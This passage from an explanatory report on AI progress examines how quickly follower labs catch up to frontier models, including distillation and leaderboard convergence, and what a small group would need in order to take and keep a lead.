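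The lag is still only several months and has not grown much, although followers on fixed budgets should fall steadily further behind. Many followers have increased their budgets, and some have improved quickly without much more training compute. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scores 142.2 points and its V3.2 model from December scores 146.5, although both used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This improvement was about 60% as fast as the frontier's average pace. V3.2 was also within four points of GPT-5, which came out four months earlier and used an estimated 16 times as much compute. The error margins are several points wide, so the exact pace is uncertain.

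Followers also use distillation, training on the answers of the leaders' models, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with Claude. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that this could make training several times as efficient, which would narrow but not close a tenfold gap in compute. Training on only about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers has passed its abilities on to other models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a maths competition test, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

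Followers can catch up this way only if the leader lets people use its best model. If a company kept that model for its own research, followers would have neither its answers to copy nor proof that the new capability was possible. The measured lag could then be shorter than the real one, since outsiders would be comparing themselves with an older model.

Different companies can also lead in different fields. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that the frontier had become more crowded on a site where users vote on pairs of answers. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, but kept their strengths. A single index can therefore hide a small company's lead in one kind of work.

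### What a small group would need to lead alone

The evidence best fits the view that small and large groups both contribute to advances. A few people can come up with a very good idea and sometimes show its promise with a cheap experiment. Making it work in the strongest models usually takes a large organisation, and other organisations then follow within months. This supports the incremental argument's claim that a lone small team is unlikely to get far ahead. It gives less support to the idea that the whole field takes part in advances on equal terms, because only a few companies can afford to use them fully.

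A small group with little compute could lead only if its method were far better than anyone else's at small scale. With a thousandth of a leading company's compute, it would need a method about 1,000 times as efficient just to match that company. Language-model research offers no precedent for a gain that large. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale from all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 combined. A very different kind of AI, such as the brain-like learner that Byrnes expects, might not follow that pattern.

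The group would also have to keep its method secret long enough to use it. Publishing it, losing staff to rivals or selling access to the model would all help others catch up. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing it within seven months. Epoch AI suggests that merely knowing something is possible can persuade rivals to put much more effort into it.

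A small group that controls a large company's computers is a more realistic possibility. If AI systems could do most of the research and engineering, a few people could direct work that now takes hundreds, and they would have enough compute to test their ideas at scale. Epoch AI expects AI research assistants to give an advantage to companies that can run more of them, which could widen the gap in capability between companies even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The small group would still depend on chips, data and published research produced by many others.
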